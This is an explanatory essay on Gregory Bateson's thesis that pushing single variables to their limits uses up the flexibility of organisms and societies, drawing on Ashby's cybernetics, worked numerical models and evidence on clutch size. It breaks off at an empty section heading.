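# Maximizing single variables and the loss of flexibility in living and social systems

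## Variables, limits and feedback: the background to Bateson's argument

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who argued that each quantity a living or social system depends on has a best value somewhere within its range. He held that maximizing one of these quantities uses up the system's flexibility, his term for its capacity to change in other respects. An animal needs some calcium in its diet, for example, but a large enough dose is toxic. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson used this example to argue more generally that everything an organism wants has an optimum quantity, with deprivation below it and toxicity above.

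The calcium example illustrates only part of Bateson's thesis. It shows that too much calcium is harmful, but not that the excess makes an animal less able to cope with cold or hunger. To argue that excess also makes a system rigid, Bateson needed an account of how the quantities in a system affect one another. He found it in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s.

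### Bateson and the cyberneticists

Bateson, the son of the geneticist William Bateson, studied mainly biology at Cambridge before turning to anthropology. He did fieldwork on the Sepik River in New Guinea and then in Bali, where he worked with the anthropologist Margaret Mead, then his wife. He described what happened next in a 1973 letter to his literary agent, which Brockman (2004) published in *Gregory Bateson*. Shortly before going overseas in the Second World War, he met the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were excited about "feedback" in electronic machinery. Bored and frustrated at his wartime posts, he thought about self-correcting circuits. On his return he went straight to the Macy Foundation in New York to ask for a conference on the subject, and learned that McCulloch had made the same request a week earlier.

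The meetings that followed were the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics. Their members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) traced everything he had written since the war to these conferences. He went on to study schizophrenia at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto and dolphins in the Virgin Islands and Hawaii, and he used the same vocabulary for all of it. That habit explains the reach of his argument and some of the resistance to it. Brockman recalled that mainstream evolutionary biologists, the natural audience for Bateson's later work, thought his ideas muddled.

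### Feedback

A variable is any quantity that can change over time, such as the amount of sugar in a person's blood, the speed of an engine, or the population of a city. Feedback occurs when a change in a variable sets off a chain of effects that alters the same variable again.

The standard example is the governor on a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weights. When it runs faster, the weights swing further apart and partly close the throttle, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When it runs too slowly, each step works in reverse. This is called negative feedback because the loop opposes whatever change set it off. The comparison with living things is older than cybernetics. Alfred Russel Wallace, in the essay on natural selection that he sent to Darwin, likened the struggle for existence to a steam engine that corrects irregularities almost before they become evident,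 and Bateson called this the first cybernetic model.

In positive feedback, the loop adds to the change. Bateson borrowed the engineers' word "regenerative" for such loops, which he defined as those in which an increase in A causes an increase in B, and so on round the circle, until an increase in the last variable causes a further increase in A. One of his social examples was boasting between rivals, where each boast provokes a bigger one. He defined a "self-corrective" loop as one with at least one link in which an increase causes a decrease. This definition is slightly loose, because two such links cancel each other, so the loop opposes change only when it has an odd number of them.

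The strength of the loop matters as well as its direction. Suppose each round of the loop adds k times the current deviation from normal, so a deviation d becomes (1 + k)d.

- With k = 0.1, the feedback is positive. A deviation of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 2 on the eighth round.
- With k = −0.5, the feedback is negative and the deviation fades: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125.
- With k = −2.5, the feedback is still negative but much too strong. The deviation goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and every correction overshoots by more than the last.

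In this simple model, a disturbance dies away only when k lies between −2 and 0. Bateson made the same point in words when he said that a physical circuit may correct itself or run away, depending on its load and timing.

A runaway ends when it meets something outside the loop, often something that breaks. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose *Design for a Brain* is the source of much of Bateson's framework, compared two thermostats set to 37°C and then pushed up to 40°C. He could predict that the temperature of the working one would stay between, say, 36°C and 40°C. The other had a part fitted backwards, and he could give no limit for it without bringing in new facts, such as the melting point of the solder.

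Bateson saw the same danger in ecology. A species dies out unless it can produce more young than there were parents, so every species in a wood or meadow has the potential for exponential growth. Competition and mutual dependence normally limit that growth. If they fail and only the food supply limits a population, the survivors end up half starved and have overgrazed what they live on.

### Homeostasis and Ashby's essential variables

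The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the way a body uses negative feedback to keep its internal conditions steady. Ashby's first example in *Design for a Brain* is blood glucose. He put the lower limit at about 0.06 per cent (60 milligrams per 100 millilitres), below which the tissues are starved of their main fuel, and the upper limit at about 0.18 per cent (180 milligrams per 100 millilitres). When glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores of glycogen into glucose. The fall also increases appetite. When glucose rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Muscles and skin also remove some, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass the excess into the urine.

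Ashby generalized from cases like this to a definition of survival. Some of an animal's variables hardly affect its life, while others are critical. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby used the term *essential variables* for those that bear closely on survival and are linked so that a large change in one leads to large changes in the others. If a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room and bacteria multiply in its tissues. On this account, an animal survives as long as its behaviour "takes no essential variable outside given limits", and behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep the essential variables within those limits.

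Each essential variable x₁, x₂, …, xₙ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ, and the animal lives while aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ holds for every variable at once. The limits enclose a rectangle on a graph when there are two variables, and an n-dimensional box when there are n. The goal is to stay inside. Animals with 0.08 and 0.12 per cent glucose both count as alive, and neither level is better under this definition. If more glucose were always better, the second animal would have a reason to move to 0.13 per cent, and the same reason would take it past the upper limit of 0.18.

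Ashby gave the idea a more abstract form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Let M₁ to Mₖ be the states in which a mouse is alive, and let C be an operation that threatens it. If the mouse always survives, C turns each state in this set into another state in the set. Mathematicians call this property the stability of a set, so theorems about stability also apply to survival. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, credits Ashby with showing that reaching a goal means keeping many interacting variables within desirable limits, rather than optimizing along one dimension.

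Stability of this kind requires movement. The governor holds the engine's speed constant by varying the steam, and the body holds glucose steady by varying adrenaline, insulin and appetite. Ashby drew a consequence that bears directly on Bateson's case: in a stable system, fixing one variable may make the rest unstable. A pair of equations shows how. Let x and y be deviations from normal, with

dx/dt = x − 2y

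dy/dt = 2x − 2y

Left alone, x would grow, but a rise in x drives up y, and y pushes x back down, so both return to zero in shrinking swings. If y is held at zero, its normal value, the first equation becomes dx/dt = x, and any small deviation in x grows without limit. Fixing y destroys the regulation that depended on its movement. The example shows that a variable can look harmless to fix even though the system needs it to move in order to stay stable. This is true of some systems and not others, so the example cannot prove that interference with a forest or an economy will end badly.

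Bateson applied the idea of limits more widely than Ashby had. Ashby set limits for the essential variables of a given species, and his procedure for finding them was to start many members of the species in different states and watch which deviations fade and which grow until the animal turns into something else. In his 1970 paper on cities, Bateson, "following Ross Ashby", gave any variable of any biological system an upper and a lower threshold of tolerance, and he counted human civilization as such a system. Ashby's procedure can't be used on a city, because nobody can start many copies of it in different states, and people disagree about what the death of a city would be. The limits for a society are therefore often judgements rather than measurements of the kind possible for an animal, and the argument is only as good as the case for each limit.

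### Monotone values and interior optima

The value of a thing is monotone if more of it is always better, or always worse. Bateson contrasted money with calcium because people ordinarily prefer $1,001 to $1,000, however much they already have. He suspected, though, that money too might become toxic once one considered its effect on its owners.

An interior optimum is an amount between the extremes that is better than either more or less. In an invented example, the benefit of a nutrient at dose x is V(x) = x(10 − x). At doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 the benefit is 9, 16, 21 and 24. It peaks at 25 at a dose of 5, then falls symmetrically, to 16 at a dose of 8 and zero at 10. If the nutrient were scarce, someone who had only seen doses between 1 and 4 would reasonably conclude that its value is monotone, meaning that more is always better.

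Diminishing returns are not enough for Bateson's claim, which requires value to fall once the variable passes some point. If each extra unit helps less than the one before but still helps, value keeps rising and the best amount is still as much as possible.

In 1949 Bateson wrote that a mammal has to keep its supply of each necessity "within tolerable limits", which allows for a wide middle range where every amount is equally good. Thirty years later, in *Mind and Nature*, he used stronger wording and wrote of a quantity with an optimum value, which suggests a single best amount. Evidence that a large dose does harm shows that there is an upper limit but doesn't identify a best amount. The argument about flexibility doesn't need one, because it depends on how close a variable is to its limits.

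### Thirty years of texts

Bateson developed the argument in separate works over three decades and never devoted a book to it. The 1949 essay "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" described the Balinese, who he thought did not try to maximize wealth or prestige. "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution", published in the journal *Evolution* in 1963, brought the idea into biology by treating an organism's bodily adjustments as a drain on its limited capacity to adjust. He wrote "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization" for a small conference he chaired in October 1970, where planners from the office of New York's mayor, John Lindsay, were to examine ecological theory. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* collected all three in 1972, and in *Mind and Nature* (1979) he stated outright that biology contains no monotone values.

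## How pushing one variable uses up a system's flexibility

Bateson set out the mechanism most fully in "Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City", a paper he took to his 1970 conference with New York's planners. He offered it as general theory and admitted that he knew little about Manhattan. It was published in 1971 in *Radical Software*, a magazine of the early video movement. Bateson reprinted it a year later as "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization", with several changes of substance. He added a sentence on maximizing single variables, a subject the 1971 text never mentions.

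The paper begins with the rise and fall of civilizations. A new way of exploiting nature, or other people, gives a society room to grow. It grows until it reaches the limits of the new method, and then it falls. Bateson called this room flexibility and defined it as "uncommitted potentiality for change".

### From one tight variable to a rigid system

Bateson's argument starts from Ashby's model of a system, in which each variable has an upper and a lower limit of tolerance. The system adapts by moving its variables within these limits. Under stress, a variable may have to stay close to one of its limits. Bateson called such a system "uptight" with respect to that variable, a word he borrowed from the youth culture of the time.

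At this point only one variable has lost its flexibility. The loss spreads because the variables are linked, so changing one of the others would push the first past its limit. For example, if a household's mortgage payments are the largest it can afford, neither parent can move to a more interesting job at lower pay or take six months off to look after a grandparent. Either choice would leave the household unable to make the payments.

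Bateson wrote that in extreme cases the system will accept only changes that move the limit itself. His example was an overpopulated society, which looks for more food, roads and houses. These make overcrowding more comfortable but leave the population the same or let it grow. He called them ad hoc measures and thought they led to worse trouble later.

Bateson had given a fuller example in March 1970, in testimony to a committee of the Hawaii State Senate. A chemist discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and it helped farmers grow more food and protected people from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. But by then, Bateson said, an industry depended on making it, the target insects were becoming immune, the animals that ate those insects were dying out, and the human population had grown. He said the world had become "addicted" to DDT. He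 thought it reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed, but the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and ospreys and bald eagles recovered there. The history fits his account of how a society comes to depend on a stopgap, but it also shows that a society can give one up.

In a passage on extinction through loss of flexibility, Bateson describes how a society adopts a course for its short-term advantage, and how the course becomes rigid and eventually proves disastrous. In the reprint, he added that this pattern is more surely lethal when people choose their courses "in order to maximize single variables". He gave no separate argument for this, but the earlier steps in his reasoning suggest one. Stress may push a variable to its limit and then ease off, but people who want as much of the variable as possible have a reason to push it there even without stress, and to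 keep it there.

### A worked illustration

A small model, which is not Bateson's own, illustrates how fast flexibility can disappear. Suppose a system has four variables, each of which can range from 0 to 1. Call the first variable x. Each of the other three must have a value y such that x + y ≤ 1.2.

When x is 0.2, the other three variables can take any values from 0 to 1, in any combination. When x is 0.7, none of them can exceed 0.5. That halves the range of each, so only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of their combinations remain. For x between 0.2 and 1, the fraction of combinations still available is (1.2 − x)³.

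| Value of x | Range left to each of the others | Joint room left to all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 34.3% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 2.7% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0.8% |

Much of the loss comes while x is still far from its upper limit. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.3 removes 27% of the combinations. The last step, from 0.9 to 1, removes under 2% of the original combinations but 70% of those remaining at 0.9.

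The loss is also easy to miss. Suppose the other three variables are all at 0.1. Someone can then raise x from 0.2 to 1 without breaking any limit, because 1 + 0.1 is only 1.1. Anyone who looked at the current values would see only that x had gone up. The loss becomes apparent when an outside event requires one of the other variables to rise to 0.5, which it can't do unless x falls to 0.7.

If x can fall back quickly, the system may come to little harm. So the argument holds only if x is hard to bring down again once someone has pushed it up, a premise that Bateson didn't state at this point. This is true of a population or a mortgage, but usually not of a thermostat setting.

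The effect also depends on strong links. If the limit on x + y is 1.9 instead of 1.2, the three variables keep 72.9% of their joint room even when x is at its maximum. If the limit is 2, x has no effect on them. The number of links matters too. With the original limit of 1.2 and x at 1, a single linked variable keeps 20% of its room, while ten together keep about one ten-millionth. Bateson wrote that being tight in one variable "commonly" restricts the others. How often and how severely this happens depends on the system, and he offered no measurements.

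He also claimed that a system's overall flexibility depends on keeping many of its variables in the middle of their ranges. The model so far doesn't support this, because its three links reduce the room only at high values of x, so the lowest values leave the most. If we add three more variables, each with a value z between 0 and 1, and require x + z to be at least 0.8 for each, the joint room of all six is 0.8% when x is 0, 6.4% at 0.2, 11.8% at 0.5, 6.4% at 0.8 and 0.8% at 1. Middle values of x leave the most room when some parts of a system need x to be low and others need it to be high.

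### A budget that shrinks by fractions

Bateson described flexibility as a resource that a society has to budget, as precious as oil or titanium. But he thought its arithmetic differed from that of a money budget. The version in Radical Software calls it "multiplicative or fractionating" rather than subtractive, while the reprint has only "fractionating".

He gave the reasoning behind these words in his 1963 essay, "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution". ("Somatic" means bodily, as opposed to genetic.) Each mutation is compatible with only some of the states in which an organism could live. An organism that carries two mutations has to live in a state compatible with both.

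Suppose S contains 1,000 states and each of two mutations is compatible with 500 of them. If the two sets are unrelated, multiplying the fractions gives half of a half, so about 250 states will be compatible with both mutations. All 500 may remain if the mutations require the same adjustments, but if they require opposite adjustments, none remain and the organism dies, a case Bateson himself mentioned. Two bills of $500, by contrast, always use up $1,000. "Multiplicative" is therefore exact only when the demands are unrelated, and "fractionating" is the safer word.

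Beneficial changes also use up flexibility. Bateson noted that a richer diet rules out the stunted patterns of growth an animal might need to meet some other demand.

His best-known example of the budget is a telephone exchange. It is most flexible when none of its circuits is in use, and most specialized and rigid when every circuit is in use and one more call would jam it.

In the 1963 essay, Bateson gave two signs of an additive budget, like those for calories or dollars: its units are interchangeable, and they are independent of one another. Free telephone lines seem to meet both tests. An exchange with ten lines and three calls has seven lines left. Multiplication appears only if one counts patterns of use. Ten lines that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. Fixing one line leaves 512, and fixing a second leaves 256. Subtracting one line is therefore the same as halving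 the remaining patterns. Bateson had something like this in mind when he compared the mathematics of flexibility to that of information theory, which uses logarithms to turn such halvings into equal steps. But no change of scale can remove the dependence of one demand on another. A telephone call takes up one line whatever the other callers are doing, while how much flexibility a mutation uses up depends on the other mutations the organism already carries.

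Bateson expected many real systems to be mixtures. If several independent circuits control the same variable, losing one is more like spending a dollar, and an organism may benefit from having such alternatives as long as they don't interfere with one another. In the reprint, he noted that appetite, habit and social convention all lead people to eat. If low blood sugar were the only trigger, any fault in that pathway would be fatal. He warned planners that they tend to build things with only one pathway.

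In 1963 he called the fractionating structure of the budget "expectable" but added that he knew of no evidence for it. He relied on everyday observations, such as people protecting the sick from bad weather, for the more basic idea that one stress reduces the ability to meet another.

Another difficulty is that he gave no unit for measuring flexibility, so the percentages in the worked illustration depend on how one measures the variables. Suppose each of the three linked variables is the size of a square plot of land, and setting x at 0.7 halves the longest side a plot can have. Each plot then keeps half its range of side lengths, and the three together keep 12.5%. But the same limit leaves each plot only a quarter of its range of areas, and the three together keep 1.6%.

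This problem doesn't affect every comparison. Everything that is possible at x = 0.7 is also possible at x = 0.2, so the system has more flexibility at 0.2 on any sensible measure. But if two policies close off different options, we have to decide how much each option matters before we can say which policy leaves more flexibility. Ecologists later built a measure of reserve for networks of flows, one of the many kinds of system Bateson had in mind. He might not have welcomed it, because the architectural theorist Jon Goodbun, in *Gregory Bateson’s Ecological Aesthetics*, describes him as critical of ecologists who concentrated on quantities of energy and matter, and sceptical that anyone could manage an ecosystem that way.

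### The acrobat's arms

A system can have plenty of flexibility in the wrong places. Bateson's example was an acrobat on a high wire. For the statement "I am on the wire" to stay true, the acrobat must be able to change the position and speed of his arms. If his arms are fixed, he falls. This is another case of Ashby's result that holding one variable still can destabilize the others.

Heart rate varies to keep blood pressure steady, much as an acrobat's arms move to keep balance. When blood pressure rises, sensors in the vessels send a signal that slows the heart, and the pressure falls. When pressure drops, the heart speeds up. *Integrated use of biofeedback and neurofeedback techniques in treating pathological conditions*, a review of treatments that train people to control such responses, describes variation in heart rate as a necessary part of this loop.

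If Bateson was right, people whose regulation is in trouble should show less of this variation. *Analysis of heart rate variability and its influencing factors*, a study from the Chinese city of Changchun, cites research that found lower variability in people with high blood pressure than in healthy people. This correlation doesn't show whether the lower variability causes the high pressure, results from it, or shares a cause with it. *The trajectory of life. Decreasing physiological network complexity through changing fractal patterns* reports more broadly that illness reduces the variability of bodily measures, with greater losses in more severe illness. It notes an exception in atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically and the heart rate varies more than in a healthy adult. An acrobat who flails his arms also moves a great deal, but he stays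 up only if his movements respond to his balance. The amount of variation is therefore at best a rough sign of flexibility in Bateson's sense.

Bateson applied his image of an acrobat on a wire to law. Legislators can easily write rules for the details of behaviour but struggle to legislate for the basic principles on which a society depends. As laws multiply, he wrote, the acrobat has less freedom to move his arms but "free permission to fall off the wire". He thought it at least arguable that for a century the United States had been holding fixed the variables that ought to move and loosening those that ought to change slowly. He offered no data for this, and someone who disagreed about which variables were basic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same laws.

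Bateson added, however, that the acrobat needs a safety net while he is still learning, because it gives him the freedom to fall. A society working out a new way of life may likewise need freedom in its most basic variables for a time. Which variables should move and which should stay still can therefore change, and Bateson left it to the planner to judge when learning is over.

### How a body wins back room

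The 1963 essay also explains how an organism can recover flexibility that it has used. Its main example is a man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet. At first he pants and his heart races. These changes keep him alive, but he can no longer use them for anything else, so he is less flexible than he was. If he stays, slower changes take over. His heart stops racing and he pants only when he exerts himself, so panting is available again for other emergencies. But the slower changes are harder to undo, and he may feel some discomfort when he goes back down.

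Bateson saw the same exchange in habit. People solve a new problem by insight or trial and error. An answer that works becomes a habit, which frees their attention for newer problems. He extended this to the ideas of a whole civilization. People stop examining the ideas they use most often, and these tend to be general ideas on which many others rest. This saves attention, but frequent use doesn't show that an idea is true, and changing it later may require changing everything that depends on it.

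In evolution, a genetic change can take over an adjustment that the body was already making. Bateson imagined an ancestor of the giraffe with a mutation for a long neck. Its heart and circulation would have to work harder to supply the raised head, and it might need changes to its balance organs, spinal discs, posture and tactics for escaping predators. All of these would use up some of the body's capacity to adjust. If a later mutation gave its descendants bigger hearts, their heads would get no more blood than before, because their bodies were already supplying enough. But their bodies would no longer have to make that adjustment and could respond to something else.

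Bateson concluded from this that evolution could not consist only of mutations that make new demands, because a series of them would together use up the organism's capacity to adjust and kill it. Other mutations must restore that capacity by fixing in the genes a change that the body had been using some of it to maintain. These mutations arise by chance, not in response to the body's adjustments, and natural selection keeps them, an idea with roots in the work of the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in the 1890s. Bateson thought it would be disastrous if organisms inherited all their bodily adjustments, because that would fix every variable in the circuit along with the useful one.

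Conversely, where a stress changes often and unpredictably, a species may do better to shift control of a characteristic from the genes to the body. Bateson called this an "anti-Baldwin effect". Harries-Jones reports in *A Recursive Vision* (1995) that Bateson proposed rules, in a letter to Konrad Lorenz, for when each effect might occur. In an unsent letter to the biologist C. H. Waddington, from about 1962, Bateson treated bodily and genetic change as parts of a single "economics of flexibility". On this view, it is better to make an adjustment permanent when the stress is constant and to keep it reversible when the stress varies.

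Part of the theory had experimental support. Waddington had bred fruit flies in which a characteristic that first appeared as a response to the environment came under genetic control. But as Bateson pointed out, Waddington had chosen which flies would breed, so the result didn't show that genetic control saves flexibility or that natural selection would favour it. Bateson proposed a test with two stresses, one that would produce the characteristic and a second that would kill much of the population. If he was right, the survivors should include more of the animals that dealt with the first stress genetically, because they would have more capacity left for the second. He also predicted that newly bred domestic animals and plants would be delicate and would grow hardier over later generations.

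According to the 1963 essay, this economics shapes the course of evolution "if and only if" the organism is operating close to its limits. An animal with spare capacity can take on another demand without noticeable effect. The city paper omits this condition, but it ought to apply to cities too. That makes the theory harder to use, because a planner would have to know how close the city already was to its limits.

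### Unused room and the planner's dilemma

Even a variable kept in the middle of its range loses flexibility if it stays too long at one value. Other variables take up the room it isn't using, until it can no longer change without disturbing them. Bateson called this a "partial converse" of his main claim and attributed it to the escalating loops in any society, which expand into any unused room.

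A river below a dam is a simple example, though not one of his. The dam keeps the water at a moderate level for thirty years, and people build houses on the flood plain. The river stays well within its limits throughout, but its upper limit falls because a level that once would have wetted only some grass would now flood homes. The same thing happens in the worked illustration. While x stays at 0.2, the other three variables can rise to 1. Once any of them has risen to 1 and become hard to move, x can't go above 0.2.

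Bateson thought people could protect a system's flexibility by using it regularly or by restraining whatever encroaches on it. Physical exercise is an example of the first, since it keeps the body's variables flexible by pushing them to extreme values for a while, and antitrust law is an example of the second. He thought his society relied too much on prohibition and might protect civil liberties better by encouraging people to know and use their freedoms. He didn't say how often a variable needs exercise or how far to push it, and each push makes the system less flexible while it lasts.

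*Encroaching flexibility*, a newsletter essay by a consultant, applies the idea to offices where everyone is always busy. Being busy brings status and there is always more to do, so work fills any gap in the day and nobody can respond to an urgent need. The essay recommends that managers create free time, encourage people to use it and protect it from new demands. The argument is based on the writer's experience with clients, and it fairly describes what Bateson's advice would mean in practice.

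The same tendency creates a dilemma for planners. They must first recommend something that gives the system more room, or nobody will be able to carry out the rest of the plan. But people and institutions have "a natural propensity to eat up all available flexibility". Suppose that in the worked illustration x is at 1 and a new technology raises the limit on x + y from 1.2 to 1.5. The joint room of the other three variables rises from 0.8% to 12.5%. If the technology also lets x rise above 1, and x grows to 1.3, the room falls back to 0.8% and the system has a larger x to support.

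An ad hoc measure that raises a limit does real good if x stays where it is. The harm comes from x growing afterward, and whether it grows has to be checked in each case. Over the half century after Bateson wrote, the world's food supply per person rose while birth rates fell in most countries, so populations do not always grow to meet a raised limit.

Bateson's answer to the dilemma was authority. He thought the ecologist less tyrannical than most welfare planners, because the ecologist aims to increase flexibility, but said that the ecologist's recommendations for guarding it "must be tyrannical". This fits badly with his reading of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Goodbun notes he often cited. Under this law, a regulator needs at least as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it has to counter. Bateson took this to mean that one part of a complex system can never fully control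 the whole, which would also apply to a planning office in a city.

### Flexibility for what?

A system can have maximum flexibility and still be of no use, like a telephone exchange that carries no calls. Bateson accepted this in general terms, writing in 1971 that flexibility is "not an absolute value to be pursued for its own sake". It matters because certain other conditions of life need it to survive, so a planner has to know which conditions those are.

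Bateson approached the question through two books on cities. In *The Uses of Disorder*, the sociologist Richard Sennett argued that tidy suburbs and planned districts let people retreat into a simplified view of life, while the friction of mixed neighbourhoods helps them grow up. Bateson sympathized, since this was close to his own point about exercising flexibility. But he thought Sennett went too far, because not every variable should be free to vary, and he complained that Sennett never made clear what sort of order the disorder was meant to preserve. The architect Christopher Alexander went to the other extreme in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, with a design for an Indian village of 600 people that took the existing culture as given and so would help perpetuate whatever was in it, good or bad.

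Bateson argued that a society should keep its means of transmission steady. In living things that have separate reproductive cells, those cells must be more stable than the rest of the body. He took the social equivalent to be the work of the family, the school and the church, and he wanted flexibility everywhere else so that this work could continue. He said it was "upside down" to see these institutions as the source of a community's rigidity, as people usually do.

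The analogy supports less than he claimed. It gives a reason for a society to have some reliable way of passing on what it knows, but it doesn't show that the family, school and church of 1970 were the right means, or what they should teach. By his own account, several of the ideas they passed on were false and dangerous. The reprint leaves out this answer, along with the pages on Sennett and Alexander.

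The theory has no rule for choosing which variables to preserve, so it can support very different recommendations. Bateson listed the refusal to tolerate epidemics and famine among the causes of modern trouble, and described both as age-old correctives for overpopulation. Someone who counts human lives among the variables to preserve would say that a society's flexibility exists to prevent famines. The model of linked variables is equally compatible with both views. Goodbun makes a related criticism, that Bateson never really asked in whose interests people organize and manage a city's flows. A single budget of flexibility for the whole city would hide the difference between households that gain from a new road and those that lose their street to it.

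## Is an optimum different from the maximum of a better objective?

A planner who keeps every variable away from its limits still has a goal, such as the city's survival. An economist could argue that this planner is maximizing the city's chance of survival, and that Bateson only proposed a better thing to maximize. If so, the contrast between optimum and maximum is a matter of wording.

### A horse too heavy to stand

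In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson extended his claim that biology has no monotone values from calcium to oxygen, food, sex, entertainment and "probably all components of relationship". He thought a relationship without conflict was dull and one with too much was toxic, and that people could have too much psychotherapy. He gave no data for these examples. Dose-response experiments can test the claim for one substance at a time, but no number of them could establish it for everything an organism wants.

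He followed the list with a fable that explains why optima should be common. A geneticist named P. U. Posif wins a Nobel Prize for a polyploid cart horse, one with extra sets of chromosomes. It is twice as long, twice as high and twice as thick as a Clydesdale, so it weighs eight times as much. Its skin has only four times the normal area and is twice as thick, so the animal overheats and its keepers have to hose it down continuously. It needs eight times the food and air, but its gullet and windpipe have only four times the normal cross section. Its bones carry eight times the weight on four times the area, which doubles the load on each square centimetre. Every morning a crane lifts it into a wheeled box, where springs take half its weight and bring that load back to normal.

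Multiplying an animal's length by k multiplies its areas by k² and its volumes by k³, so whatever depends on area falls behind whatever depends on volume as the animal gets bigger. Bateson generalized that trouble comes, sometimes suddenly, when linked variables grow along different curves. For example, adding cars to a road makes little difference until there are enough to cause a traffic jam.

The fable depends on the horse keeping its shape. Elephants are far heavier than Clydesdales but can stand because their legs are thicker in proportion. A whale ten times as long as a harbour porpoise has 1,000 times the volume, 100 times the surface and about twelve times the thickness of blubber. Bateson called the big whale's heat budget "totally mysterious", though he guessed that it sheds heat through its fins and tail. The best size for an animal depends on what else about the animal can change,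 so an optimum is always relative to what is held fixed.

### The Balinese and the umpire

In his 1949 essay on Bali, Bateson tried to explain how a whole society could do without maximizing. He started from John von Neumann's game theory, in which every player wants as much as possible of one thing, usually money. Bateson objected that mammals are not like this, since calcium can't replace vitamins and an amino acid can't replace oxygen. But he thought competition could train people to pursue one or two simple quantities, such as money or prestige. He believed this had happened in America and among the Iatmul, whom he had studied in New Guinea and whose rivalries were self-reinforcing.

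He found little of this in Bali. People saved pennies until they could afford a lavish ceremony, spent the money and started again. The few who kept accumulating wealth seemed odd to their neighbours, some of whom disliked them. Two men who had quarrelled would register the quarrel with an official and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine, which kept the hostility at its current level. A village could not sell an animal from its herd for less than it had paid, but it did not have to seek a higher price.

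To explain how such a society might work, Bateson imagined a game whose players can go bankrupt. An umpire changes the rules to keep them all in the game. Bateson then replaced the umpire with a council of the players, who compete in daily life but agree in council to stop any simple variable from growing so large that it causes irreversible damage.

The essay is based on what Bateson and Mead saw in Bali in the late 1930s. Bateson acknowledged that one Balinese kingdom had conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok two centuries earlier, and that nobody had studied the psychology behind it. The steadiness he admired also had drawbacks. Nobody could compete for a higher place in the caste system or the village council, and people worried constantly about mistakes of etiquette.

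Bateson partly conceded the economist's point. After saying that the Balinese maximize no simple variable, he added that they seemed to "maximize something which we may call stability". On that description, the Balinese and the Iatmul each maximize something different.

### Completing the objective

The objection is that any optimum can be rewritten as a maximum. If x* is the best value of some variable, the function −(x − x*)² is zero at x* and negative everywhere else, so it reaches its maximum at x*. A thermostat that holds a room at 20°C maximizes −(T − 20)², which is 0 at 20°C, −1 at 19°C or 21°C, and −25 at 15°C. Bateson's advice would then amount to telling people to add something they had left out of their objective.

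The algebra alone proves little. Someone has to know x* before writing the function, so it can't help find the best temperature. Calling this "maximizing" also makes the word so broad that it covers every steady behaviour. The objection is much more serious when the optimum maximizes a real, countable quantity.

The number of eggs a bird lays can have an optimum. Suppose that each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − 0.1n, because the parents have to divide the food among them. The expected number of surviving young is then n(1 − 0.1n), which is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six. Five eggs is the optimum because it maximizes the number of surviving young, which has no optimum of its own, since more is always better.

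A 1995 review of *Mind and Nature* on the website Danny Reviews similarly argued that, other things being equal, a plant that produces more seeds in its lifetime does better in evolutionary terms. The reviewer acknowledged that this might not be a counterexample, because Bateson's idea of a monotone value was unclear.

Other things are often not equal. Macmillan's *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs*, a textbook chapter, reports that among 14 populations and species of goldenrod, plants with more seeds had smaller ones, but it adds that the expected trade-off often doesn't appear in other organisms. The trade-off doesn't refute the reviewer even where it exists. The success of a plant or a bird is roughly n × p, where n is the number of offspring and p is each one's chance of survival. A larger n is always better if p is fixed, but there may be a best n if p falls as n rises. Bateson's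 claim fits the second case, but he worded it as if it covered both.

### Why great tits lay too few eggs

The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. Oxford researchers tested this on great tits, following 4,489 nests over 22 years and adding or removing chicks in 603 of them. According to a teaching page from McGraw Hill, the birds laid eight eggs on average, but the nests with the most surviving young had twelve.

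An admirer of Bateson might see restraint in this. A biologist who wanted to keep the maximizing model would look for a factor Lack had left out, most obviously the parents' own survival. If a large brood wears the parents out, they raise fewer broods later, so a smaller clutch could produce more young over a lifetime.

Recent evidence gives that explanation little support. *The optimal clutch size revisited* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined studies of more than 30 bird species and found very little trade-off between raising more young and surviving, except where experimenters had pushed parents to exaggerated effort. An earlier version of the study, *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, suggests that within a species, raising more young barely affects survival until effort reaches the extremes found across species. This pattern is closer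 to Bateson's early phrase "within tolerable limits" than to a single best value.

Anyone can complete an objective on paper, but the missing term is a guess about the world and may be wrong. Variation between seasons is another candidate for that term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad years are equally common, and that a large clutch multiplies a family line by 2 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, while a small clutch multiplies it by 1.3 and 0.9. The large clutch has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.1. But after one good year and one bad year, the large-clutch line has shrunk to 0.8 times its original size, while the small-clutch line has grown to 1.17 times. If this pattern continues, the large-clutch line eventually dies out despite its higher average.

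### Two crops

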